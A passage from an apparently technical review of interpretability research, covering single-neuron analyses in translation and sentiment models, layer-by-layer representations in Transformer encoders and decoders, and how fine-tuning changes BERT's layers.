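Many of the neurons that recur across networks track simple properties. In the English–Spanish network, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance of neuron 464 and 88% of the variance of neuron 342. The word's identity explained 94% of the variance of neuron 260. Eight of the top ten neurons by minimum correlation mainly tracked position, compared with three of the top ten by maximum correlation.

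Other neurons respond to structure that a reader would recognise. Bau and colleagues searched each of 15 translation networks for the neuron that best detected words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They scored neurons by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of such words a neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The best neuron's score ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across the networks. In one English–Chinese network, the best neuron scored 0.76 and the next best 0.38, so the property was fairly concentrated in one neuron. In two other networks, the two best neurons had nearly equal scores, both below 0.4.

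Tense was harder to detect. One neuron in an English–Arabic network detected it with an F1 of 0.56. Its values were positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It was also negative on "held", which lacks the usual "-ed", so it did not rely on spelling alone. But it was weakly positive on "videos" and "punishments", probably because they end in "s". Its best matches had absolute correlations with it of up to 0.69 in the French networks, 0.51 in the Chinese networks and 0.33 in the autoencoders. Chinese does not usually mark tense, and an autoencoder only has to copy the word.

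These results don't show how much translation depends on the parenthesis or tense neuron alone. The loss of 15 to 20 points came from 50 neurons together, and the neurons for position and word identity may account for most of it. Better evidence about individual neurons comes from changing their values.

### Changing the tense, number and gender of a translation

Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense, and overwrote their values at the source word with

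α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current property (such as past tense), μ₂ is its average for the desired one (such as present tense), and β sets the size of the change. With β = −1, α equals μ₂. A change counted as successful if the source word then aligned with a target word that had the desired property.

Results for the English–Spanish network were as follows:

| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
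|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

BLEU fell by 2 points at the highest success rate for tense. Many of the failures were partial. When the researchers tried to turn present into past, 42% of the verbs did not align with a word in either tense. The success rates may include words that the network would have translated in the desired way anyway.

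Bau and colleagues suggested that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense. Spanish grammar may be another reason, because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender and the network can only change it by using a different noun. In one example, the translation of "The interested parties" changed from the feminine "Las partes interesadas" to a phrase with the masculine "partidos", which means political parties. For number, a small change to one neuron produced the correct singular "La parte interesada", but a larger change produced "Gran útil", which is singular but nonsensical.

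In some of the tense examples, the researchers had to set the neuron to extreme values, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. The output of a standard LSTM neuron stays between −1 and 1, so the decoder never received such values in training. These examples show that the neuron can push the translation towards another tense, but they are weak evidence that the network normally uses it to convey tense.

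### Local and distributed information

The supervised ranking by Dalvi and colleagues starts from a labelled property instead of other networks. They trained a linear classifier to predict, say, parts of speech from an encoder's neurons, and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Training minimised

−Σ log P(label | neuron values) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the weights. The λ₁ term pushes most weights to zero and so favours a few specialised neurons. The λ₂ term favours sharing the weight among neurons that carry the same information. Using both, a method called elastic-net regularisation, allows the classifier to find single neurons as well as groups.

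The researchers then kept only some of the neurons and measured accuracy twice, with the original classifier and with one retrained on the remaining neurons. These are the results, in per cent, for English words in the English–French encoder:

| Neurons kept | Part of speech: original classifier | Retrained | Semantic tag: original classifier | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – | 90.1 | – |
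| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 74.2 | 87.8 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 51.5 | 85.6 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 16.3 | 73.4 |

The original classifier is almost useless with only the bottom 10% of neurons, but one retrained on them labels 80.6% of parts of speech correctly. The information is therefore spread widely, although the top neurons carry more of it. Much of it may just be word identity. A lookup table of each word's most frequent tag scored 91.6% on parts of speech, more than the retrained classifier did with the top 20% of neurons. On semantic tags, the table scored 84.2%, slightly less than the classifier did with the top 10%.

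The model concentrates information about some labels in fewer neurons than others. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that made up a quarter of the total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, while question adverbs such as "where" needed fewer than ten and names of months only a couple. The ten words that most activated one neuron were nine month names and "presidential". Single neurons seem to represent small, closed sets of words best, perhaps because a classifier can recognise such words without much context.

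Translation depended more on neurons that recurred across networks than on those most useful for labelling words. Zeroing neurons in order of their usefulness for part-of-speech or semantic tagging reduced BLEU less than zeroing the most recurrent neurons, but more than zeroing the least recurrent ones.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues trained a language model, an LSTM variant with a single layer of 4,096 neurons, to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a linear classifier to predict whether a review was positive from the layer's cell values at the end of the review. With an L1 penalty, like the λ₁ term above, the classifier relied on surprisingly few neurons. One of them tracked sentiment, although the researchers had not been looking for a readable neuron.

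A simple threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons, a difference of about 145 of the 25,000 test reviews. Radford and colleagues inferred that the neuron held almost all the sentiment information the model retained, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) repeated the claim for a wider audience.

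They also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text. With the value at 1, the model wrote mostly praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, so the neuron can influence what the model writes. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, which may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. Other neurons may also carry sentiment, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy from different sources of the same information.

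Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the neuron from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. Three of their four datasets contain short reviews, while IMDB has full-length ones. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Neurons used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
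| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

On every dataset, classifiers using the other 4,095 neurons did better than those using only the sentiment neuron. Removing the sentiment neuron from the full set never lowered the score by more than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford dataset, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The claim that this neuron holds almost all the information is therefore wrong, though it is still unusual for one neuron to perform nearly as well as a hundred.

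Their deletion changed only the input to the classifier. The sentiment neuron was still active while the language model processed the review, and may have passed information to other neurons. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier doesn't need the neuron, but it doesn't show whether the language model does. Testing that would require removing the neuron while the model processes text and measuring how much worse it predicts the next character.

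The final cell values also mostly reflect the sentiment of the last words of a review, which was not apparent from the classifier's high accuracy on ordinary reviews. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each test review in the Stanford dataset, the accuracy of the classifier that used all neurons fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.2%. Adding one word to the longer IMDB reviews had little effect, but adding ten reduced accuracy to between 50% and 53%. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole review was much less affected.

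Later work on larger language models looked for a direction instead of a neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across several models and tasks, and that intervening on it changes the models' output. A direction can combine many neurons, so this result is consistent with both the sentiment neuron's success and how easily a classifier can replace it.

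### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make single neurons much more predictive. Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, examined the 768 neurons of BERT's final vector at the special position that stands for the whole text. They chose the most accurate neuron by cross-validation on the training data, then added others one at a time. Before fine-tuning, they trained only a linear classifier on BERT's frozen output. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

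| Dataset | Classes | Before fine-tuning: best neuron | Best five | All | After fine-tuning: best neuron | Best five | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 67.0 | 77.4 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| AG News | 4 | 43.5 | 70.3 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 17.7 | 53.7 | 99.0 | 60.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

After fine-tuning on IMDB, one neuron was as accurate as all 768. More than 50 neurons, about 7% of the total, each scored above 93% on their own, so removing the best one would probably change few labels, though Matton and de Oliveira did not test this. Classifiers for AG News and DBpedia came close to full accuracy with about as many neurons as classes.

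Single neurons in a fine-tuned BERT may classify well because fine-tuning rewards the model only for separating the classes. The vectors can then collapse into a few groups, and any neuron whose value differs between the groups becomes a good classifier. A highly predictive neuron in a fine-tuned network is therefore less surprising than the one Radford and colleagues found in a model trained only to predict text.

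### Neurons at different depths

These experiments provide little evidence about differences between layers. Bau and colleagues studied only the top encoder layer, the sentiment model had only one recurrent layer, and Matton and de Oliveira examined BERT's final vector. Dalvi and colleagues seem to have ranked the neurons of both encoder layers together, since their 50 neurons were 2.5% of the total. That implies a total of 2,000, which matches two layers with 500 neurons in each reading direction. They did not report how many of the top neurons came from each layer.

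In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) gave a single classifier the neurons of all layers at once and counted how many of the most useful ones came from each layer. In BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons were enough to predict parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all of them. Predicting supertags, which are detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours, took 1,500 neurons. In XLNet and a Transformer version of ELMo, the neurons for parts of speech came mostly from lower layers and those for supertags from higher ones. In BERT, both kinds were spread over all layers.

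Part of this pattern could come from differences in the scale of the neurons' values. The size of the weight a classifier gives a neuron depends on how much that neuron's values vary, and Sajjad and colleagues warn that this variance differs greatly between layers. They recommend rescaling the values before ranking the neurons.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether neurons at different depths of a multilingual version of BERT affect its output. They ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between, for example, past and present verbs, then shifted the top neurons towards the average for the other tense. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word in the other form, such as "made" for "makes". For English tense, shifting 30 neurons succeeded for 38% of words at layer 2,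 34% at layer 7 and 46% at layer 12. For Spanish gender, with 30 to 60 neurons, the rates were 37%, 33% and 35%. Control did not improve steadily with depth in either case.

Rankings from more accurate probes were usually worse at finding neurons that changed the output. Zeroing neurons was also a poor way to find them. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without affecting the model's predictions. When they zeroed the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2, the model made errors on 1% of words, and none of those errors changed only the gender. When they shifted the same 50 neurons instead, 37% of words changed in gender and nothing else.

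## What a Transformer translation encoder keeps and discards at each layer

Blevins and colleagues found that phrase information faded near the top of a recurrent language model but not near the top of a translation encoder. They could not tell whether the task explained this, because the networks also differed in architecture and training data. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, removed most of the other differences. They trained the same Transformer architecture on the same text for three tasks and followed each word's vector from layer to layer. The translation encoder mostly kept the word's identity. The other two networks discarded much more of it, and one of them rebuilt it in later layers.

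### One Transformer, three tasks

Each network had six layers with 512 units and eight attention heads, and all started from the same random weights. The main experiments used an English–German news translation corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs. The patterns also held with other random starting weights and with English–French corpora of up to 38 million pairs.

The first network learned to translate, and the researchers studied only its encoder. The second was trained on the English sentences alone and learned to predict each word from the words before it. The third learned to restore missing words, the task that also makes up most of BERT's training. The researchers selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the rest unchanged.

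In "The soup was not good.", the next-word model has to predict "was" from the vector at "soup", and the masked-word model has to predict "soup" itself. In the translation network, the decoder uses this vector together with those at all the other positions, so the encoder doesn't predict anything directly from it. In all three networks, the vector also supplies information to other positions in the next layer, so it can usefully keep information that the prediction at "soup" does not need.

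The objective was almost the only difference between the three networks, but the masked-word model also trained for a fixed million steps, while the others trained until they converged. The next-word model also cannot see later words, while the other two read the whole sentence, so comparing translation with masked-word prediction is cleaner than comparing either with next-word prediction.

### How much a vector reveals about its word

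Voita and colleagues used mutual information, which Belinkov linked to probing, to estimate how much knowing a vector reduces uncertainty about the word at its position. The same vector of 512 numbers almost never occurs twice, so they could not count how often each vector occurs with each word. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords, grouped similar vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters, and used each vector's cluster in its place.

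If the only words were "soup" and "film", and they were equally common, the uncertainty about the word would be 1 bit. If each cluster contained only one of the words, knowing the cluster would remove all the uncertainty, so the mutual information would be 1 bit. If 90% of the vectors in each cluster belonged to one word and 10% to the other, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. If the clusters were evenly mixed, the mutual information would be 0.

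In the next-word model, information about the input word fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less sharply. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues called the fall "context encoding" and the recovery "token reconstruction".

They also measured how much information the vectors carry about the word each model has to predict. For the masked-word model, they used only positions where a random word had replaced the original, so that the input and the correct answer differed. In both language models, information about the input fell as information about the answer rose. The translation encoder doesn't have a word to predict at each position, so only the loss of information about the input applies to it.

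A layer cannot contain more information about the sentence than the layer below it, but a single position can regain information from other positions. Voita and colleagues explained the recovery in the masked-word model this way. The clusters allow another explanation. Clustering ignores differences between vectors in the same cluster, so the middle layers may still record the word in a form that has little effect on which vectors are close together. The top layers would then only have to make that effect larger again. For the same reason, the falling curves show that word identity matters less to the arrangement of the vectors, but the vectors may still contain it.

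Voita and colleagues cautioned that mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample of high-dimensional vectors, so they repeated the analysis with other methods.

### Changes between layers

One of these methods was PWCCA, the weighted form of canonical correlation analysis. The researchers compared layers on more than 100,000 word occurrences from 5,000 sentences. There are far more occurrences than the 512 units in a layer, so the comparison avoids the small-sample problem that Kornblith and colleagues identified.

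At the same layer, networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks trained on the same objective from different starting weights. The translation encoder and the masked-word model were more similar to each other than either was to the next-word model. This may be because both see the whole sentence, or because both have to represent the current word rather than the next one.

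In the translation encoder, the difference between one layer and the next shrank steadily towards the top, and the first layers added most of the context. Neither language model showed this steady decline, which fits the idea that these models first encode the context and then turn it into a prediction.

Frequent words also changed more than rare ones at every layer of the translation encoder. The same was true in the next-word model, but the difference shrank towards the top. In the masked-word model, rare words changed more in the upper layers, where the network has to recreate their identity.

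To measure a word's influence, Voita and colleagues prevented all other positions from attending to it at one layer, then compared the other words' vectors with and without this restriction. Rare words generally had more influence than frequent ones, and in the translation encoder their influence was extreme at the first layer. In *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a plain-language account of the study, Voita suggested that rare words change little and affect their neighbours more because they carry a lot of information. Prepositions and conjunctions fit the same pattern, since they change a lot and have little influence.

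The extreme influence of rare words disappeared when the researchers retrained the translation and next-word models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random. They had earlier found that translation encoders have one attention head in the first layer that tends to point to the rarest tokens in a sentence, and they now attributed this head to overfitting. The retraining shows that the effect depends on uncorrupted training input, but a drop in translation quality on new text would be better evidence of overfitting.

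### What nearby vectors have in common

Voita and colleagues then examined which properties determine whether two vectors are close. They took 100 words and 1,000 occurrences of each, found the nearest vectors to each occurrence, and checked whether these neighbours shared a given property with it. Unlike a probe, this method has no classifier that could learn the property from labelled examples.

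To test word identity, the researchers mixed the 1,000 occurrences of each word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words whose initial vectors were most similar to it. If a layer ignored identity, only about 10% of an occurrence's nearest neighbours would be the same word. The results followed nearly the same three curves as the mutual information estimates. Plots of "is", "are", "was" and "were" showed the four words mixing more and more from layer to layer in the next-word model and, to a lesser extent, in the translation encoder. In the masked-word model, they separated again. The agreement between the neighbour test and the mutual information estimates makes it less likely that the curves are an artefact of the clustering, though both rely on distances between vectors.

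The translation encoder kept more information about a word's position in the sentence than the language models did. Even at its top layer, occurrences of "it" were visibly arranged by position. A translation model needs the order of the source words to build the target sentence, whereas a position number is of little use for choosing the next word.

The networks also differed in what they kept about neighbouring words. In the next-word model, the word to the left mattered less towards the top, while information about the word to the right, which the model is trained to predict, increased. In the masked-word model, the importance of both neighbours grew until layer 2 and then declined.

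The researchers used supertags to represent syntactic context. In "The cook made the soup", the supertag of "made" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning that the verb takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. The next-word model first accumulated information about the left part of the tag, then lost it as information about the right part formed. In the masked-word model, the whole tag mattered less in the upper layers. Voita writes that vectors in the translation encoder remained grouped by supertag in the upper layers, but the evidence she cites is a two-dimensional plot of a single word, "is".

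These results fit Blevins and colleagues' explanation for their recurrent networks, that a prediction displaces grammar in the upper layers. They also suggest that Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks identified nearby words better than trained ones did because no training objective had caused them to discard information. Neither explanation has been tested directly on recurrent networks with matched data.

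### Probes and attention in encoders for seven target languages

In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained classifiers to predict grammar or meaning from the six-layer encoders of models that translated English into seven languages. They concluded that lower layers learn more about syntax and higher layers more about semantics. Voita and colleagues did not train such classifiers in their later work.

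Raganato and Tiedemann's probe was a small decoder that read the frozen encoder's vectors and produced a sequence of tags. The tags marked parts of speech, chunks (short phrases such as "the soup"), named entities or semantic categories. They call the first processing stage layer 0. For the English–German encoder, the scores in per cent were as follows:

| Layer | Part of speech | Chunks | Named entities | Semantic tags | Length errors in part-of-speech test |
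|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 84.8 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 85.9 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 85.7 | 24.1 |

Part-of-speech accuracy falls by more than five points after layer 2, a much larger drop than in the recurrent encoders. Semantic tagging accuracy varies by less than two points across layers, so the evidence that later layers lose syntactic information is stronger than the evidence that they gain semantic information.

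But the probe may have caused much of the drop. It had to determine how many tags to output, and the last column shows how often it got the number wrong. Raganato and Tiedemann inferred that information about sentence length vanishes after the third layer. A probe that loses track of its position in a sentence will also assign tags to the wrong words. The two tasks whose results deteriorated had longer test sentences, averaging 21 words (parts of speech) and 24 words (chunks), compared with 13 for named entities and six for semantic tags. The apparent division between syntax and semantics could therefore partly reflect sentence length. A probe that classifies each vector separately, like those in the recurrent studies, would avoid this problem.

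The length result and Voita and colleagues' finding that position survives to the top layer could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. The vector at "soup" can encode that it is the second word without making it easy to tell where the sentence ends.

Raganato and Tiedemann also looked for grammar in the attention weights. All the models shared four patterns: attention to the word itself, the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence. Heads in the first layer focused more often on the word itself. To compare the weights with grammar, they treated each head's weights as links between words, extracted the strongest tree connecting all the words in the sentence, and counted how many words the tree attached to the correct grammatical parent.

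The best of the 336 heads in the seven encoders attached 38.9% of words correctly. Random weights scored 10.1%, a simple rule that links neighbouring words in a chain scored 35.1%, and a trained parser scored 88.2%. The attention trees and the simple baselines were all given the sentence's correct root. Most of the high-scoring heads linked each word to the next one, so their scores are better evidence that grammatically related words are often adjacent in English than that the heads compute grammar.

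In a separate test, the English–German encoder also helped with translation into Turkish. The English–Turkish system had only about 206,000 training sentences and reached 6.2 BLEU. Starting from the English–German encoder and continuing to train it raised the score to 7.9. Keeping that encoder fixed gave 6.9, so its top layer already held information that a Turkish decoder could use.

### How far the encoder has translated each word

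In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) tested whether the decoder does all the translating, as one might expect if the encoder keeps the identity of the source word. They used a six-layer English–German system. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the layer's vectors to the input of the system's frozen output stage, and measured how often this produced the correct German word. The method resembles the tuned lens.

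For the encoder, they also had to match English positions with German ones. They used a weighted combination of the 48 attention patterns between the decoder and the encoder. Layer 0 here means the word vectors. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder without the layer's self-attention | Decoder without the layer's cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7 | 13.7 | – | – |
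| 1 | 41.9 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 26.1 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.8 |
| 6 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 69.0 |

The English word vectors alone gave the right German word 41% of the time, and the six encoder layers added 8.5 points in small steps. When Xu and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random one, both the word vectors and the top layer scored 23.7%. The method can get almost a quarter of the words right without a trained encoder, but the rise from layer to layer depends on training. Czech–English results were similar, which matters because English and German share many subwords that a system can copy.

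The score at layer 0 may be high partly because the source word vectors, the target word vectors and the output stage all used the same matrix. An English word's vector was therefore already in the space from which the system chose German words. A system with separate matrices might score lower there.

Xu and colleagues also sent the encoder's vectors through the linear map and the output stage to produce a crude translation without the decoder. This translation kept the English word order. With vectors from the top encoder layer, it matched 48.6% of single words in the BLEU calculation and had a BLEU score of 13.5, compared with 62.0% and 33.3 for the full system. The encoder thus provides many of the right words, but putting them together depends mostly on the decoder.

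This is compatible with the finding that the encoder preserves word identity, because a linear map can easily find "Suppe" from a vector that clearly identifies "soup". The small gains in higher layers may come from words such as "bank", whose translation depends on the sentence.

### The layers of the decoder

Each decoder layer applies self-attention to the part of the translation written so far, then cross-attention to the encoder's top layer, and finally a feed-forward network. The decoder predicts the next target word at each position. Xu and colleagues gave it the correct preceding words from the reference translation.

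The decoder's accuracy rose slowly over the first three layers, jumped by 20.9 points at layer 4 and 11.1 at layer 5, and levelled off at layer 6. Xu and colleagues described the layers that add little as "lazy". The low scores in the early layers are less surprising than they seem, because before the first layer the decoder's vector contains only the previous target word and its position, with no information from the source sentence. The encoder's vectors, by contrast, start with the word to be translated, and the test also tells the probe which source positions to use.

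The last two columns of the table show accuracy when the researchers skipped one of the two attention steps in the layer under study. At layer 4, skipping cross-attention lowered accuracy by 19.7 points, and skipping self-attention lowered it by 15.6. Each loss is most of the accuracy that the layer adds, so the layer seems to need both the source sentence and the translation so far to choose a word. In layers 5 and 6, cross-attention mattered more than self-attention.

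*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) measured how narrowly each layer of a six-layer German–English decoder focuses its cross-attention. Concentration rose from 0.21 in the second layer to 0.33 in the last, with the largest increase at the end. The third to fifth layers attended to the source in similar ways, and the paper suggested they might be redundant.

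Xu and colleagues' results suggest that attention patterns alone are a poor guide to how much a layer contributes. In their decoder, the third, fourth and fifth layers added 8, 21 and 11 points of accuracy. Removing the last layer's cross-attention lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 points, although the last layer had the most concentrated attention in the German–English decoder. The comparison is loose because the two systems translate in opposite directions.

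*Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether an English passive should stay passive in Chinese. In two systems with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, accuracy tended to rise with depth in the encoder but was similar across the decoder layers. In a smaller system with six encoder layers, the probe on encoder layer 3 was the most accurate. The choice of grammatical voice may therefore be readable well before the decoder selects a particular word.

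### Depth compared with training objective

Xu and colleagues used their results to redesign the network. With ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, it scored 28.5 BLEU, slightly above the original's 28.0, and translated 2.3 times as fast. With 18 encoder layers and four decoder layers, it scored 29.4 and was still 1.4 times as fast as the original. With 11 encoder layers and one decoder layer, it scored 27.0, below the original.

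The second decoder layer predicted 68.8% of words correctly in the two-layer decoder but only 26.1% in the six-layer one, though both networks learned the same task from the same data. With only two layers available, the second learned to do work that the six-layer decoder spread over its upper layers. We therefore can't infer much from a layer's number without also knowing how many layers remain before the output.

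Voita and colleagues trained Transformers with the same number of layers on different tasks and found that the layers encoded different information. Near the top, the next-word model encodes more about the coming word, the masked-word model encodes more about the current word, and the translation encoder still represents the current word and its position. We therefore cannot simply apply a map of BERT's layers to a translation encoder of the same depth, even though both are Transformers that read the whole sentence.

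Later research on larger models supports the importance of the training objective, though usually with less control over other differences between models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely a text's vectors spread out at each layer. In models trained to predict the next token, the vectors became much more compressed in the middle layers, while masked-word models changed less. Image models trained to predict the next piece of an image showed the same compression, so Skean and colleagues concluded that the objective mattered more than the type of data. But their main comparison used existing models, such as Pythia and BERT, which also differ in training data and size.

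The mild changes found in BERT are compatible with the two phases of the masked-word model, because vectors can remain equally spread out while the properties that separate them change.

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared next-token models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole text from noise. Models trained with diffusion from the start had more redundancy in their early layers and relied less on the most recent tokens. The paper stressed that the effect of the training objective is hard to separate from the effects of architecture and starting weights.

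Voita and colleagues also proposed that next-word models might be a poor starting point for other tasks, because their upper layers discard the current word and only predict the next. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) provides some support. Among models with 210 million parameters, masked-word training averaged about 85% on three sentence-classification tasks, compared with 82.8% for next-word training. The masked-word models led by three to five points at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the next-word model matched most of them on sentiment. These scores do not show whether the loss of word identity caused the difference.

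Changing the training objective can also change a layer's vectors in ways that probe accuracy doesn't show. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) combined masked-word training with a second task, in which the network predicts its own internal vectors. This spread the vectors more evenly through the space, but linear probes on them were about as accurate as before.

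## Where the class label takes shape in fine-tuned Transformer classifiers

Voita and colleagues trained each of their Transformers from random weights on a single task. Most Transformer classifiers instead start as language models, which learn to predict words, and then go through a short second training on labelled texts, called fine-tuning. The first training encourages a model to represent words and grammar, while the second rewards only the correct label. Fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers, yet the label can often be read from layers well below the top. It is harder to establish which layers compute the label.

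### From language model to classifier

BERT places a special token in front of every text. The vector at this position can collect information from the whole text through attention, and the classifier uses the vector's value at the top layer, h, as a summary of the text. An output layer converts h into a probability for each class c, p(c | h) = softmax(Wh). For two classes, the matrix W contains 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, compared with about 110 million in BERT. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) trained W and all of BERT's weights together to raise the probability of the correct label.

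Suppose a new classifier gives "The soup was not good." a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". The error signal is then 0.7 for the positive score and −0.7 for the negative one. Training adjusts W and calculates how h should change to reduce the error. It adjusts the top layer's weights to move h in that direction, then repeats the calculation for each layer below, down to the word vectors. The learning rate, which scales each change, has to be small. Sun and colleagues used 0.00002, and training failed to converge at 0.0004.

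The output layer does not use the top layer's vectors at the other positions, so the prediction does not get worse if the top-layer vector at "soup" no longer encodes that the word is a noun.

Lower layers seem to add little to the summary once the whole model is fine-tuned. In *MaxPoolBERT*, Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2025) took each unit's largest value at the special [CLS] position across the last three layers. This raised accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, only from 92.55% to 92.62%.

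### Changes at each depth of BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it picks out the part of a passage that answers a question, and in dependency parsing it links each word to its grammatical parent. Only MNLI involves labelling a whole text.

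They compared the original and fine-tuned models with representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares patterns of similarity between examples. They correlated the two models' patterns for 5,000 tokens, so a score of 1 means that fine-tuning left the pattern intact.

On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning hardly changed the lowest layers for any task. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original model. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5. Changes were larger on text from the fine-tuning task, so the Wikipedia scores understate how much training changed the MNLI model's representations of MNLI sentences.

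Similarity scores do not show whether a change matters for the task, so Merchant and colleagues also restricted which layers they fine-tuned. When they froze the bottom layers and trained the rest, MNLI accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD performance fell noticeably once three or fewer layers were trainable, and parsing deteriorated sooner.

They also cut off the top layers and fine-tuned what remained. They write that three layers were enough for accuracy comparable to the full model's on MNLI, although a figure caption gives layer 6. They concluded that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. This may reflect the dataset more than the difficulty of inference, because earlier work had found that models often exploit shortcuts in MNLI, such as words that the two sentences share.

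To find out what linguistic information survived, they trained probes on both versions of the model. The scores below are F1 in per cent, and the other columns give the change from the original BERT.

| Property | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
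| Semantic role | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Relation between nouns | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

Most of the losses are small, although some exceed the roughly 0.7-point variation between fine-tuning runs. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting. But these probes gave one score per model, not per layer. A second probe, which recovered grammatical trees from single layers, did slightly worse on the MNLI and SQuAD models, particularly at the last layer.

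### How many layers need training

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, tested how many final layers have to change. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture but longer pretraining on more data. They froze the word vectors and at least half the layers, and trained the rest. These are their accuracies on SST-2, in per cent:

| Model | All layers trained | Some final layers trained | Only the output stage trained |
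|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 92.7 | 90.8 (last 3) | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 94.3 | 93.3 (last 5) | 80.2 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 93.4 | 92.7 (last 6) | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, 24 layers | 95.1 | 95.1 (last 7) | 79.2 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that only about a quarter of a model's layers need fine-tuning to reach 90% of its full quality. That standard is lenient for sentiment, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy and the 12-layer BERT reaches 92% of its full accuracy with no layers fine-tuned. The researchers also excluded CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, as an outlier. BERT's score on CoLA fell from 58.3 to 47.5 when only the last three layers were fine-tuned.

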